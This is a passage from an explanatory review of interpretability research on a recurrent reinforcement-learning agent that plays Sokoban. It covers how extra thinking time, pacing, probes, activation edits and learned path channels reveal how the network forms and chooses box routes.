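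A simpler iterative process could also benefit from extra time. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a small project that preceded the Sokoban research. The researcher trained a network on labelled examples to mark the solution in 9 × 9 mazes, scoring it after a random number of iterations, and then ran it on a 33 × 33 maze. The network closed off squares with only one open neighbour, since these cannot lie on the route between the start and the exit. Closing a square may turn its neighbour into a dead end, and after enough rounds only the route remains.

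Such a network copes with larger mazes and needs more iterations for longer corridors, but it never follows a possible route or compares two of them. There would be a strong case for calling this planning by the behavioural standard of Guez and colleagues. Sokoban probably cannot be solved by anything quite so simple, because moving one box changes which routes are open to the others. Still, the gain from thinking time shows only that the DRC improves its answer over repeated ticks, not that it represents future moves or assesses their results.

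### The thinking benefit over the course of training

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues measured how much extra thinking time helped the agent over the course of training by comparing its success with eight thinking steps and with none. A strong effect appeared within the first 70 million environment steps, about 3.5% of the full run. After that, the effect kept growing on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones.

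The early start suggests that iterative computation develops while the agent's heuristics are still improving. At 100 million steps, the agent solved 47.9% of medium levels without thinking time, compared with 76.6% at the end of training. Bush and colleagues found that in the first 50 million steps of their own run, the benefit of thinking time grew along with the accuracy of probes that read planned moves from the network.

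Garriga-Alonso and colleagues offer two explanations for the later decline on medium levels. The agent's heuristics may have improved, so that fewer of these levels needed extra computation. The agent may also have learned to take time when it needed it, which would make forced waiting at the start unnecessary. They did not distinguish between these explanations, but one way to try would be to count how often the agent delays at successive stages of training.

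The comparison with the ResNet casts some doubt on whether recurrence especially helps the DRC on hard levels. By the end of training, the DRC solved 42.8% of hard levels and the ResNet 26.2%, even though the ResNet had more than twice as many parameters. But the DRC was also better on easy levels, and versions of the two networks that performed equally well on easy levels performed about equally well on hard ones. Either the ResNet achieves something similar within a single pass, or these hard levels reward planning over good heuristics less than one would expect from levels labelled "hard". Later probing found a readable plan in the ResNet too, which favours the first explanation.

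### Pacing

The replication's DRC had no action for standing still. In some levels, it walked back and forth several times before pushing any box, then solved the puzzle. The researchers call this pacing and suspected that it gave the agent time to compute. After six forced thinking steps, the agent went straight to the first box and played the same solution.

In the medium validation levels, the agent made 13,702 cycles, in which it returned to a game state it had already visited. Most began within the first five steps of a level. Forcing the agent to think for six steps at the start removed about 75% of these early cycles, compared with about 60% for the smaller DRC(1,1).

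In a second experiment, the researchers took each cycle of N steps, wherever it occurred, and held the agent still for N steps instead. In 82.39% of cases, no new cycle began during the next N steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then went through exactly the same game states for at least 30 steps as it had after walking the cycle. Standing still gave the network as much computation as walking and often led to the same moves, so the walking itself seems to have contributed little.

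Evidence from inside the network supports the same conclusion. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues used a probe to read the planned box movements and measured how quickly its predictions improved. The probe's F1 score rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and 0.60 points outside them, so the plan improved 60% faster while the agent was pacing. Another comparison, on medium levels, gave 1.40 and 0.84 points. The researchers matched cycle and non-cycle steps by time step but took the non-cycle steps from different levels. An agent may be more likely to pace where its first plan is poor, and a poor plan has more room to improve, so part of the difference could reflect the choice of levels.

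Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Pacing Outside the Box* that the network uses cycles to formulate a plan, but the experiments support a slightly weaker claim, that its plan improves during cycles. An agent might walk in circles because it has not settled on a route. In one specially built level with two equally good paths, the agent took three steps to the right, returned to the start and went left. It had little to work out there, and choosing either path at once would have earned more reward. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a cycle also performed poorly, with an F1 score of 31.0 against 12.8 for a constant guess. None of these results shows that the network represents cycles as a way to gain time.

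### Why training allows the agent to delay

One might expect reward-based training to eliminate pacing, because a six-step cycle adds 0.6 points in penalties and delays the reward for finishing. With the discount factor of 0.97 used in training, a reward of 10 is worth about 4.0 at the start of the level if it arrives after 30 steps, and 3.3 if it arrives after 36.

A rough calculation shows when delaying the first move can increase reward. A solved level earns about 10 points, while a failed one ends at around −8 or lower because the penalties continue until time runs out, so the difference is roughly 20. On medium levels, solving an extra 4.6% of puzzles would add about 0.9 points per level on average, more than the 0.6 lost by waiting six steps. But the agent trained on unfiltered levels, and it solved 99.3% of those by the end of training. Even if extra thinking let it solve all the rest,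 it would gain only about 0.14 points per level. Thinking for six steps before every puzzle would therefore reduce reward unless it also shortened the solutions, while thinking only on difficult puzzles could increase it.

Training therefore usually rewards the agent for acting quickly. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues similarly suggest that an agent might get more reward by solving most levels quickly and accepting an occasional avoidable failure. This incentive also explains why forced thinking can improve a fully trained agent, since the extra steps in the test allow computation that would often have lowered its total reward during training.

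To test the role of this penalty, the researchers trained agents that could wait without moving. They set the penalty for waiting between 0.05 and 0.1 points, so it was never larger than the penalty for an ordinary step and in some runs was half as large. These agents waited instead of moving in cycles. Even the smaller penalty reduces the agent's reward, so training would discourage waiting if the extra ticks did not help the agent collect more reward later.

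The experiment also makes it less likely that the agent paces only because it fails to choose between two directions. If that were the reason, it would not obviously stand still instead when given the option. A model-free agent can evidently learn from reward to spend steps on computation, although its training objective has no term for thinking. The agent could still be using those steps either to compare possible solutions or to let a set of interacting heuristics settle, and no pattern of waiting and walking would show which.

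## Finding and changing the plan inside the Sokoban agent

If extra ticks improve a plan, researchers should be able to read that plan from the network's memory cells, watch it develop and change it. Bush and colleagues attempted all three with their own DRC(3,3), which they trained for 250 million steps, about an eighth as long as the replication described above. It solved 97.3% of new levels. Its input was an 8 × 8 grid without the outer wall, with seven numbers encoding what each square contains.

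### Two labels for each square

Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would store its plan square by square, because each move in Sokoban affects only neighbouring squares and the network preserves the layout of the board. They defined two concepts for each square. The agent approach direction is the direction the agent will be moving when it next steps onto the square. The box push direction is the direction the agent will next push a box off the square. Each concept takes the value up, down, left or right, or "never" if the event will not happen again in the episode.

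Consider a 3 × 3 room with one box in the centre and a target in the bottom right corner. The agent starts in the middle of the left column and solves the level in four moves. It moves right, which pushes the box into the right column, then up, then right, then down, which pushes the box onto the target. At the start, the squares have these labels, with the agent approach direction first and the box push direction second:

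| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | never / never | up / never | right / never |
| Middle | never / never (agent) | right / right (box) | down / down |
| Bottom | never / never | never / never | never / never (target) |

After the first move, both labels for the centre square change to "never", because the agent will not step onto it again or push another box off it. The labels depend on the agent's later moves, so the researchers could assign them only after an episode ended.

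These labels differ from a list of future actions because they contain no times, and on a board with four boxes they do not show which box the agent will push first. To see whether the network also stores a timed list, Bush and colleagues trained probes on the whole board's cell state to predict the agent's action between one and ten steps ahead. These probes did only slightly better than probes trained on the raw input. So if the network has a plan, it seems closer to a map of directions than a sequence of moves.

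### Reading the labels

The main probes were 1x1 probes, which read only the 32 cell-state values at one square. Each has one weight per value for each of the five labels, or 160 weights in all. A 1x1 probe gets no input from the rest of the board, so it can't compute a route itself. If it correctly predicts that a box will leave a currently empty square to the left in 20 moves, the network must already have encoded that information at the square. The researchers trained separate probes for each layer on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes with new levels.

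Accuracy would be a poor measure here, because most squares have the label "never". In the small room above, a probe that always answered "never" would be right about the box push direction for seven of the nine squares. The researchers therefore calculated a separate F1 score for each label,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of the probe's predictions of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. Macro F1 is the plain average over the five labels, so "left" counts as much as "never". For the box push direction, a 1x1 probe trained on the raw input scored 96 for "never", 31 for "right" and 0 for each of the other directions, which gives a macro F1 of only 25. Averaging the published scores for each label in the same way gives the following results:

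| Probe input | Agent approach, 1x1 | Agent approach, 3x3 | Box push, 1x1 | Box push, 3x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input | 23 | 46 | 25 | 52 |
| Layer 1 | 80 | 88 | 87 | 94 |
| Layer 2 | 86 | 89 | 93 | 95 |
| Layer 3 | 85 | 90 | 87 | 94 |

A 1x1 probe on the raw input receives only the contents of one square, so its low score is expected. The 3x3 probes are a better comparison because they also receive the eight surrounding squares. Adding these neighbours roughly doubles the score on the raw input but raises the scores on the network's cells much less, which suggests that the network stores each label mainly at the square it describes. Even the 3x3 baseline covers only a small part of the board. The gap between its score and the scores on the network's cells shows that the network has gathered information about the future from further away, but not how it did so.

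### How the decoded routes develop

Applying a probe to every square produces a map of arrows for each tick. The arrows usually form routes from boxes to targets, and often make up a complete solution early in the episode. The box routes contain fewer mistakes than the agent's own path. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network mainly plans how to move the boxes and then fits the agent's movements to those routes.

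On levels that the researchers designed for easy inspection, some routes grew forward from a box towards a target, and others grew backward from a target towards a box. In one level, a forward route from the bottom right box joined a backward route from the top right target. Several routes could grow during the same tick.

Some routes also changed. In one level, the first decoded route took a box down a short corridor to a nearby target, which could not work because the box would have blocked the corridor before the agent could get round to its other side. Over the next few ticks, a longer route replaced it. In another level, two boxes had routes to the same target for the first three ticks, although one of them could not reach any other target. By the fifth tick, the other box had a route to a different target.

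These changes are the main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, but Bush and colleagues give only five examples of each pattern and do not count how often it occurs. The pictures are also consistent with two explanations: the network may predict the blockage and reject the route, or a stronger signal may replace its first guess. Whether the process amounts to search depends on the network's weights, which a later study examined.

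The evidence that the plans improve over time is stronger. The researchers held the agent still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes and decoded its plan after each of the 15 extra ticks. The macro F1 for both concepts rose in all three layers, so the plans came closer to what the agent later did.

A set of corridor levels connects this improvement to distance. A box and a target lie at the far end of a corridor, and another target lies at its entrance with a box beside it. Pushing the nearby box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and ruins the level. The researchers tested 80 levels for each corridor length and recorded how many thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half of them:

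| Corridor length in squares | Thinking steps needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

Each thinking step therefore covered about four more squares of corridor, or slightly more than one per tick, although a signal could in principle cross nine squares in a step. A procedure like the dead-end filling in the previous section would also take longer on longer corridors. But in the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded path grew backwards from the far end, and the agent's planned first push changed when the path reached the entrance.

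### Changing the route

To test whether the agent uses these routes, the researchers edited them by adding the probe's weight vector wₖ for a label k to the cell-state values g at a square:

g′ = g + wₖ.

The researchers built two sets of levels in which the agent normally takes the shorter of two routes. In the first set, the agent can walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one. At every step, they added the "never" vector to every square of the short path. They also added the vector for the direction of the long path to its first square, until the agent stepped onto it. In the second set, three boxes are next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by a short or a long route. Here they added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route, and a direction vector to the box's starting square until the agent pushed the box off it.

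Each set had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. An edit succeeded only if the agent went on to solve the whole level by the long route. For comparison, the researchers repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size. The table gives averages over five probes or five random vectors:

| Edited layer | Agent route, trained probe | Agent route, random vector | Box route, trained probe | Box route, random vector |
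|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random vectors had standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so some of these vectors must have worked quite often. Disturbing the short route may be enough to send the agent the other way.

A related problem is that the agent never steps onto a wall, so a probe trained to recognise "never" squares may partly have learned to recognise walls. Adding the "never" vector could then make the short route look closed, and the agent would plan around an imaginary wall. That would still suggest planning, but the edit would have changed the agent's picture of the board instead of its plan. When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" edits and changed only the long route, success fell much more for agent routes than for box routes. The box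 edits may therefore be the better evidence, despite their lower success rates.

The most persuasive edits helped the agent, because random damage might easily make it take a detour but is much less likely to make it solve a puzzle. The researchers built 200 more corridor levels, none of which the agent could solve without thinking time. They then added an arrow that marked the agent's step into the corridor, an arrow that moved the nearby box out of the way, or both. With these edits, the agent solved levels that it otherwise failed, much as it did with extra thinking time.

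The effect depended on the layer. In layer 2, the arrow into the corridor worked very well, while the arrow for the box did no better than a random vector. In layer 3, the box arrow worked much better than the agent arrow. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between routes in layer 2 or on the way to layer 3. This is plausible, but the success rates alone don't establish it.

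### Plans and thinking time during training

Early in training, the benefit of thinking time grew along with the accuracy of the probes, as one would expect if the agent uses these routes to plan. Bush and colleagues measured both on copies of the network saved every million training steps. They trained new probes for each copy, because the labels depend on how that copy behaves, and counted how many of 1,000 medium levels the copy failed without thinking time but solved after five thinking steps.

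The gain from thinking was also larger in copies whose decoded plans improved more during the 15 extra ticks, which fits the proposed explanation more closely. But many other abilities improve early in training, so any two of them would tend to rise together. The count also leaves out levels the agent loses by thinking longer. This evidence fits the idea that the agent uses the decoded plans, but the edits test it more directly.

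### Edits on hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues tested their own DRC(3,3) on ordinary hard levels instead of specially built ones. Their probes read the outputs and cell states of all three layers, a total of 192 values per square. The box-direction probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves even 50 steps ahead.

They also edited the activations more precisely. If h is the list of activations and p is the probe's list of weights for the desired direction, the edit is

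h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) × max(0, α − h·p),

where h·p is the probe's current score for that direction and α is the score the researchers want. If the score is 12 and α is 30, the edit raises it by exactly 18. If the score is already above 30, the edit changes nothing. The researchers also set the scores for the other labels to zero. They report that edits on hard levels needed this method to have an effect.

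| What the probe predicts | F1 | Edits that worked, on average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box the agent will move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target it will fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

An edit that sends a box in an arbitrary direction may require the agent to make the level unsolvable, and the box edits seemed to fail when they led to an obvious deadlock. To allow for this in the best-case figure, the researchers tried all three alternative directions for a box and counted a success if at least one worked without causing such a deadlock.

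However, making three attempts would raise the success rate anyway. If each attempt independently worked 49.3% of the time, at least one of three would work 87% of the time, slightly more than the 82.5% observed. The same calculation for the agent's direction gives 20%, which almost exactly matches the observed figure. The best-case results therefore do not confirm that the agent resists mainly the harmful edits, and 49.3% is the more informative number.

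The low success rate for the agent's direction may partly reflect the choice of label. Taufeeque and colleagues predicted the direction in which the agent leaves a square, while Bush and colleagues predicted the direction in which it arrives. Bush and colleagues also tried the leaving direction, but their 1x1 probes decoded it less well. Editing individual channels worked much better, as mentioned in the first section, which also suggests that the probe caused the low success rate.

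The two groups tested edits to box routes under different conditions, so their success rates of 80.6% and 49.3% don't show which group edited routes more successfully. Bush and colleagues counted a whole level with two workable routes as one trial. They edited several squares over many steps, and the agent had to complete the long route. Taufeeque and colleagues counted a single time step on a hard level as one trial. Their edit could require a bad move, but it only had to change the immediate direction. The networks and the strength of the edits also differed. The F1 scores are not comparable either, because Taufeeque and colleagues pooled the labels instead of averaging their separate scores.

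Taufeeque and colleagues call their test more rigorous, and it did cover 24,000 cases from difficult levels. But redirecting one move is weaker evidence of a long-range plan than diverting an entire route. The other group used simple, specially built levels only to test its edits. It trained and tested its probes on standard Boxoban levels, contrary to what Taufeeque and colleagues say.

The agent often abandoned an edited plan once the editing stopped. In one nearly empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues used the box-direction probe to steer the first four steps along a roundabout route. The agent took those four steps, then switched to a shorter route. They suggest that editing only one square leaves contradictory information in the others. The network also receives the board again at every tick, so it can use the board to rebuild a good route.

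### Unfamiliar boards

A network that uses a general procedure to connect boxes to targets should still work on levels unlike those in training. Bush and colleagues decoded sensible routes on levels with five or six boxes, and on levels where they had removed the agent. On some levels without an agent, the routes later disappeared, and the researchers could not explain why.

Bush and colleagues also changed the walls during play. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the network found another in all five examples they show. This is better evidence of evaluation than a route that changes unprompted, because the researchers controlled what made the old route fail. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in only three of five examples. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop looking for better ones. A network that repaired broken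 routes without comparing alternatives would show the same pattern.

Taufeeque and colleagues found a level in which the repair never succeeds. The agent pushes one box onto a target, pushes it off to make room for a second box, and repeats the exchange indefinitely. They say such failures are rare and the network usually resolves conflicts between boxes.

They also tested the network on larger boards. The convolutional layers can process a board of any size, but the final layers accept only the 10 × 10 grid used in training. Without retraining the convolutional layers, the researchers replaced the final layers with probes that predict the next action at every square, and combined the predictions into a single choice. On medium levels, this replacement agreed with the original output 77.9% of the time.

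The modified agent then attempted a public collection of Sokoban levels:

| Size of level | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No larger than 10 × 10 | 221 of 486 | 45% |
| Larger in one dimension | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| Larger in both dimensions | 64 of 484 | 13% |

The largest levels it solved had three to four times the area of the training levels, and one level required 128 thinking steps. The lower success rates on larger boards can't be attributed to size alone, because the collection includes puzzles that the researchers found difficult. The imperfect replacement for the final layers probably also caused some failures.

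In a simpler test, the researchers built levels in which the agent must push boxes through a long zigzag passage. It solved every level up to 15 × 15 and none from 16 × 16 upwards, however long it had to think. On the larger boards, it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but never found the complete route. If the network could extend a route indefinitely by repeating the same local step, a longer passage would only take more time. The procedure therefore does not seem to be fully general, although it extends well beyond the training boards.

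### Other networks and another game

The standard DRC is unusually well suited to this kind of planning because its cells match the squares of the board and it runs several ticks per move. Bush and colleagues therefore also tested a DRC(9,1), which runs only one tick per move. They could reliably read box routes from layers 6 to 8 and the agent's path from layers 8 and 9. Editing box routes worked much better in layer 6 than in layer 8, although the probe was slightly more accurate in layer 8. The network may work out the box routes in layer 6 and then just pass them to later layers.

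Bush and colleagues also trained a ResNet with 24 blocks, which must compute any plan in a single pass. The 1x1 probes for box routes improved until about layer 10, and those for the agent's path until about layer 16. In two of four examples, a complete solution had formed by layer 10. Edits to both kinds of route worked very well in the first layer after the researchers made the added vectors four times as large. They call this evidence preliminary, but it suggests that a network can learn to form this kind of plan without recurrence, using successive layers for some of the computation that the recurrent agent spreads over successive ticks.

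Taufeeque and colleagues describe a different ResNet inconsistently. In their introduction, they mention a causal plan representation in this network, but then say that only their finding about pacing applies to it. That must be a mistake, because a network without memory gains nothing from pacing. In their appendix, they say instead that only the finding about plan representation holds. A probe that read all the layers together predicted box directions with an F1 of 84.5, almost as high as for the DRC, while the best single layer reached only 63.9. Their evidence comes only from probes, with no edits to the network, so they have shown that its activations predict future box moves, but not that it uses this information.

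The evidence from a second game, Mini PacMan, is more limited. The agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it, and can eat the ghosts for a short time after swallowing a pill. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on 13 × 13 mazes and found little sign that it represented agent approach direction, the concept that had worked in Sokoban. After trying other concepts, they found that a 1 × 1 probe could predict which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. Predicting the direction as well required a 3 × 3 probe.

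The decoded paths often led towards a pill or an edible ghost, and large parts of them changed as the game went on. Bush and colleagues describe this as forward planning over a varying distance, unlike the routes in Sokoban, which run to the end of the level. Such long routes would be much less useful in Mini PacMan because the ghosts move. But the researchers chose the 16-step concept after another had failed, and they did not edit the paths to see whether the agent would follow them. So the agent may be planning its route, or its activations may only predict where it will go out of habit.

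## How the Sokoban network builds and chooses its plan

The probes and edits showed that the Sokoban agent stores routes for its boxes and uses them when it acts, but not how the network works out those routes or whether it compares them. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues answered much of this by reading the weights of the replication's DRC(3,3). They found that the network repeats a few simple operations on every square at every tick.

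### Path channels

The network has three layers of 32 channels, so its output after each tick consists of 96 grids of numbers. The researchers inspected all 96 by hand and sorted them into groups:

| Group | Channels | What an active square means |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box will leave this square in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will leave this square in the channel's direction |
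| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of two or more directions |
| Next action, local | 4 | The agent, standing here, will move in the channel's direction |
| Next action, pooled | 4 | The same information, copied to every square |
| Entity | 8 | Usually a target, sometimes a box or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unclear |

The path channels are the 59 box, agent and combined channels. If a box will move down twice and then right twice, a "box down" channel is active on the first two squares of its route and a "box right" channel on the next two. These activations form much the same map of arrows that the probes decoded, but reading them doesn't require training a probe.

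Many of the channels store their map one or two squares away from the true position, and some mark a planned move with a strongly negative number. The description below corrects for both, so "active" always means that the channel marks a planned move. The shifted maps may be one reason edits based on the earlier probes often failed, since those edits changed all channels at the same square.

One map cannot store two different moves from the same square, so the network uses two kinds of path channel. Short-term channels predict moves up to about ten steps ahead, and long-term channels predict moves from then until the end of the level. Suppose one box will soon cross a square to the right, and another will later cross it downwards. A long-term channel stores the later push, while a large negative signal from the short-term "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel. Once the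 first box has crossed, the signal disappears and the later push moves into the short-term "down" channel. The researchers saw this transfer for every direction except up.

The memory-erasing test from the first section supports this account of where the plan is stored. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced the share of medium levels solved by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for erasing the 37 non-path channels. Erasing all 59 path channels reduced it by 57.6%. If these drops are relative to the usual solve rate of 76.6%, the network still solved about 32% of medium levels with no stored path, presumably because it can rebuild part of a plan within each step.

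This test shows where the network keeps information between steps, which is different from showing which channels matter. The 37 other channels include the next-action channels, and those control the agent's moves almost completely. The researchers demonstrated this on 10,000 game steps by editing channels to make the agent move differently:

| Edited channels | Edits that worked |
|---|---|
| Next action, pooled | 99.7% |
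| Next action, local | 98.9% |
| Box and agent movement together | 88.1% |
| Box movement | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% |
| Earlier probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Earlier probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

The scores near 100% are weak evidence of planning, because these channels come just before the final layers and editing them is close to editing the output. The gain over the probe is large for the agent's own path but within the margin of error for boxes. The researchers think the score for the agent's path would have been even higher if they had excluded the steps on which the agent was pushing a box, because the box channels determine the move on those steps. All of these scores count an edit as successful if any alternative direction worked, so they are generous in the same way as the best-case probe results in the previous section.

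### Starting and extending a route

In a simple example, a single wall square stands in the middle of an open floor. A box touches the wall's upper left corner, and the target touches its lower right corner. The box has two shortest routes to the target, either down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice.

The network begins with short fragments of the plan at the box and the target. The encoder has no nonlinear step, so the researchers could multiply its weights with those of the following layer to get one 9 × 9 filter for each channel's gate. These filters respond to the colours that stand for boxes, targets and the agent. They activate nearby squares ahead of a box in the channel's direction, and nearby squares from which a push in that direction would lead towards a target. In the example, "down" and "right" both become active at the box. "Right" also becomes active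 just left of the target, and "down" just above it.

The network then lengthens the fragments with plan extension kernels, which are 3 × 3 blocks of weights that determine how one channel's activity at a square affects the activity of the same or another channel at the squares around it. Straight kernels extend a fragment in the same direction. For "down", the forward kernel passes activity to the square below, where the box would be after the push, and the backward kernel passes it to the square above, from which the box would have come. Turning kernels connect different directions, for example "down" on one square to "right" on the next. Fragments therefore grow forwards from the box and backwards from the target until they meet.

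The straight kernels have larger weights than the turning ones, so a route tends to continue in the same direction until something stops it. These weights contain a rule about where a pushed box ends up, although the training objective did not specify one.

The researchers' textbook-like patterns are averages over many kernels. Some of the individual "box down" kernels they display have the ideal pattern, but most do not, and the researchers describe most of these as shifted by a square or having an extra square or two. The average may therefore make the network look tidier than it is, although the interventions described below support the same mechanism.

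The kernels alone would extend a route past the target or through a wall. The encoder and the entity channels prevent this by adding negative values at targets, walls and the squares beside boxes. In one demonstration, the straight kernels spread activity onto the box and target squares at either end of a finished route, and the negative values cancelled it.

The network also has to turn a box route into a series of agent moves. To push a box down, the agent must stand above it and move down, so the network copies "box down" into an "agent down" channel one square higher. The agent channels have their own extension kernels, which connect the agent to the box. The local next-action channels then pick out the move at the agent's current square, and the pooled channels copy it across the board for the final layers to use. After the move, the encoder receives the new positions of the agent and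 box and removes the completed step from the plan.

The network carries its plan from one move to the next mainly by feeding its layers' outputs back in, and less by storing it in the memory cells. When the researchers replaced all the cells' values with averages at the start of each step, performance fell by 21.3%. When they did the same to the layers' outputs, the agent could not solve any level.

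### Pruning a blocked route

In this network, the output gate ranges from −1 to 1, so a wall can reduce a square's activity to zero or make it negative. The extension kernels spread negative values as well as positive ones. If a route growing backwards from a target runs into a wall, the forward kernels carry the negative value back along the route, erasing the route square by square. A weaker alternative can then grow from an earlier junction.

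Taufeeque and colleagues traced this process on a specially built 20 × 20 level. A route growing from the target reached a junction where it could continue straight or turn. It continued straight because the straight kernels are stronger, then turned at one wall and hit another. Negative activity spread back from the second wall and weakened the route at the junction. The other branch then grew and joined the route coming from the box. When the researchers forced the activity at the second wall to be positive, the network kept the first route, and its plan went through the wall.

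They repeated the intervention on 512 levels, in cases where a planned move had lost more than half its strength in one step after a neighbouring square turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in the short-term channels, such as the competition between directions described next. Because they selected cases that already looked like pruning, the percentages do not measure how often the network prunes routes in ordinary play.

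The mechanism also helps interpret the episodes in which Bush and colleagues saw one decoded route replace another. They could not tell from their pictures whether a blockage had caused the change, but a blockage did cause it in at least the 20 × 20 level.

### Choosing between two equal routes

In the example with one wall square, both routes reach the target in four pushes and neither is blocked, so there is nothing to prune. Both routes grow at the same time, so "down" and "right" start out equally active at the box's square. The network chooses between them through inhibition. Each short-term box channel reduces the activity of those for the other directions at the same square, so a small lead grows until only one direction remains. The long-term channels do not take part in this inhibition, so the network can keep later moves without suppressing them.

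A toy calculation shows how this works. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from the network. At each tick, let the two activities at the box change as follows, with results limited to the range from 0 to 1:

new down = 1.3 × down − 0.6 × right + 0.2

new right = 1.2 × right − 0.6 × down + 0.2

The 0.2 represents support from the rest of each route, and the −0.6 terms represent the inhibition. "Down" sustains itself slightly better than "right" (1.3 versus 1.2). The real network is also biased toward "down", which breaks ties.

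| Tick | Down | Right | Down, no inhibition | Right, no inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Inhibition leaves the box with one clear direction after five ticks. Otherwise, both directions would reach full strength and the network would have no basis for choosing between them.

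The researchers found the same behaviour on a real level, which was built to have two equally good routes. Both routes were visible early in the first environment step. Four ticks later, during the second step, "down" had become dominant at the box. When they set the kernels between the "box down" and "box right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active. This tests the mechanism directly, but only on one level.

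### Large boards and unlabelled channels

The extension kernels explain why the agent could not solve zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15, a failure described in the previous section. On a 40 × 40 board, the researchers saw the activity of a route fade after 10 to 15 squares. Training on 10 × 10 boards had never required longer links, so the weights were only just strong enough for links of that length. When the researchers multiplied the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2, the agent could solve zigzag levels up to 25 × 25 and one 40 × 40 level. The main text of the paper gives the factor as 1.4, but the detailed account shows a network with that setting stuck in a loop. The researchers predicted from the mechanism which weights to strengthen, so the improvement is good evidence that they have understood how routes grow.

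The researchers understand the rest less completely. They could not label 21 of the 96 channels, which they describe as not very useful. To check their labels, they tried to reproduce each channel's activity from a few simple features of the current board, then added features for the future moves of the agent and boxes. The added features raised the average correlation from 23.4% to 48.0% for the combined path channels and from 15.5% to 40.3% for the unlabelled channels, a similar increase. Some of the unlabelled channels may therefore carry part of the plan in a form that the researchers did not recognise.

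They also cannot explain how the agent decides to switch between boxes, which it sometimes does to save walking. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can change the chosen route for no apparent reason. This gap is significant because choosing which box to push first is a large part of what makes Sokoban hard.

Using an automatic labelling method, the researchers also found path channels, extension kernels and inhibition between directions in four other DRC(3,3) networks trained from different random starting points.

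### The dispute over "search"

Researchers have disagreed about whether this process counts as search, and one group has changed its description twice.

| Account | Competing routes | Measure of how good a route is | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 | None found at the same time | None found | No explicit search (low confidence) |
| Bush and colleagues, 2025 | One route replaces another | Inferred from these changes | Resembles parallel bidirectional search |
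| Path-channel preprint, 2025 | Two routes active together | A value function | Search with a transition model |
| Path-channel paper, ICLR 2026 | Two routes active together | Something similar to a value function | "Planning-like algorithm" |

The 2024 definition of search allows a network to evaluate competing plans with heuristics. By then, Taufeeque and colleagues had seen planned routes change, but they had not found two routes present at once or any mechanism for choosing between them.

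The level with two equal routes provides both. The earlier probes could easily have missed them because the researchers trained the probes to predict what the agent eventually did, and those labels don't include rejected routes. The researchers also excluded the first five steps of each episode from the probe data because the plan was still forming. On the two-route level, the competition at the box was over by the second step.

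Bush and colleagues had already compared the network's planning to bidirectional search, which works from the start and the goal at once and can be much faster than searching from one end. They suggested this could explain why the DRC rivals agents with built-in forward search. They also noted that standard planning algorithms extend one position at a time, while a convolutional network can extend several routes in the same tick. The extension kernels confirm their description of how routes grow.

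The 2025 preprint of the path-channel study made the strongest claim, matching parts of the network to four components of a search algorithm: a representation of states, a transition model that gives the result of each action, a heuristic for deciding what to explore next, and a value function for choosing the final plan. The conference version is more cautious. Its abstract refers to "part of a learned transition model" and a "planning-like algorithm", and its main text describes path activity as resembling a value function and explains how the two differ.

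The central measurements, including the 57.6% drop, are the same in both versions. The main addition, a check on four more networks, strengthens the evidence, so new results do not explain the softer wording. The wording is also inconsistent. The conference paper still says the network implements bidirectional search, and its passage on mesa-optimizers refers to a "learned value function" without qualification. In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call it "sort of a value function".

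The more cautious description of the transition model is right. The network has learned that a push moves a box one square unless a wall blocks it, but no one has found a representation of the board as it will look after several pushes. A* and Monte Carlo tree search work with complete future positions, in which every box is where the earlier moves would have left it. The path channels instead represent all the routes on the current board, though the long-term channels preserve some information about order.

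Whether the network has a value function is harder to settle. A route's strength depends partly on where it leads, since targets strengthen it and obstacles weaken it. When negative activity from a distant wall changes the direction chosen at a junction, the network is responding to a consequence of the planned moves, which seems enough to call the process evaluation. But the evaluation is crude. It mostly separates routes that connect from routes that do not, and it chooses between connecting routes for reasons that have little to do with their merit, such as which has fewer turns.

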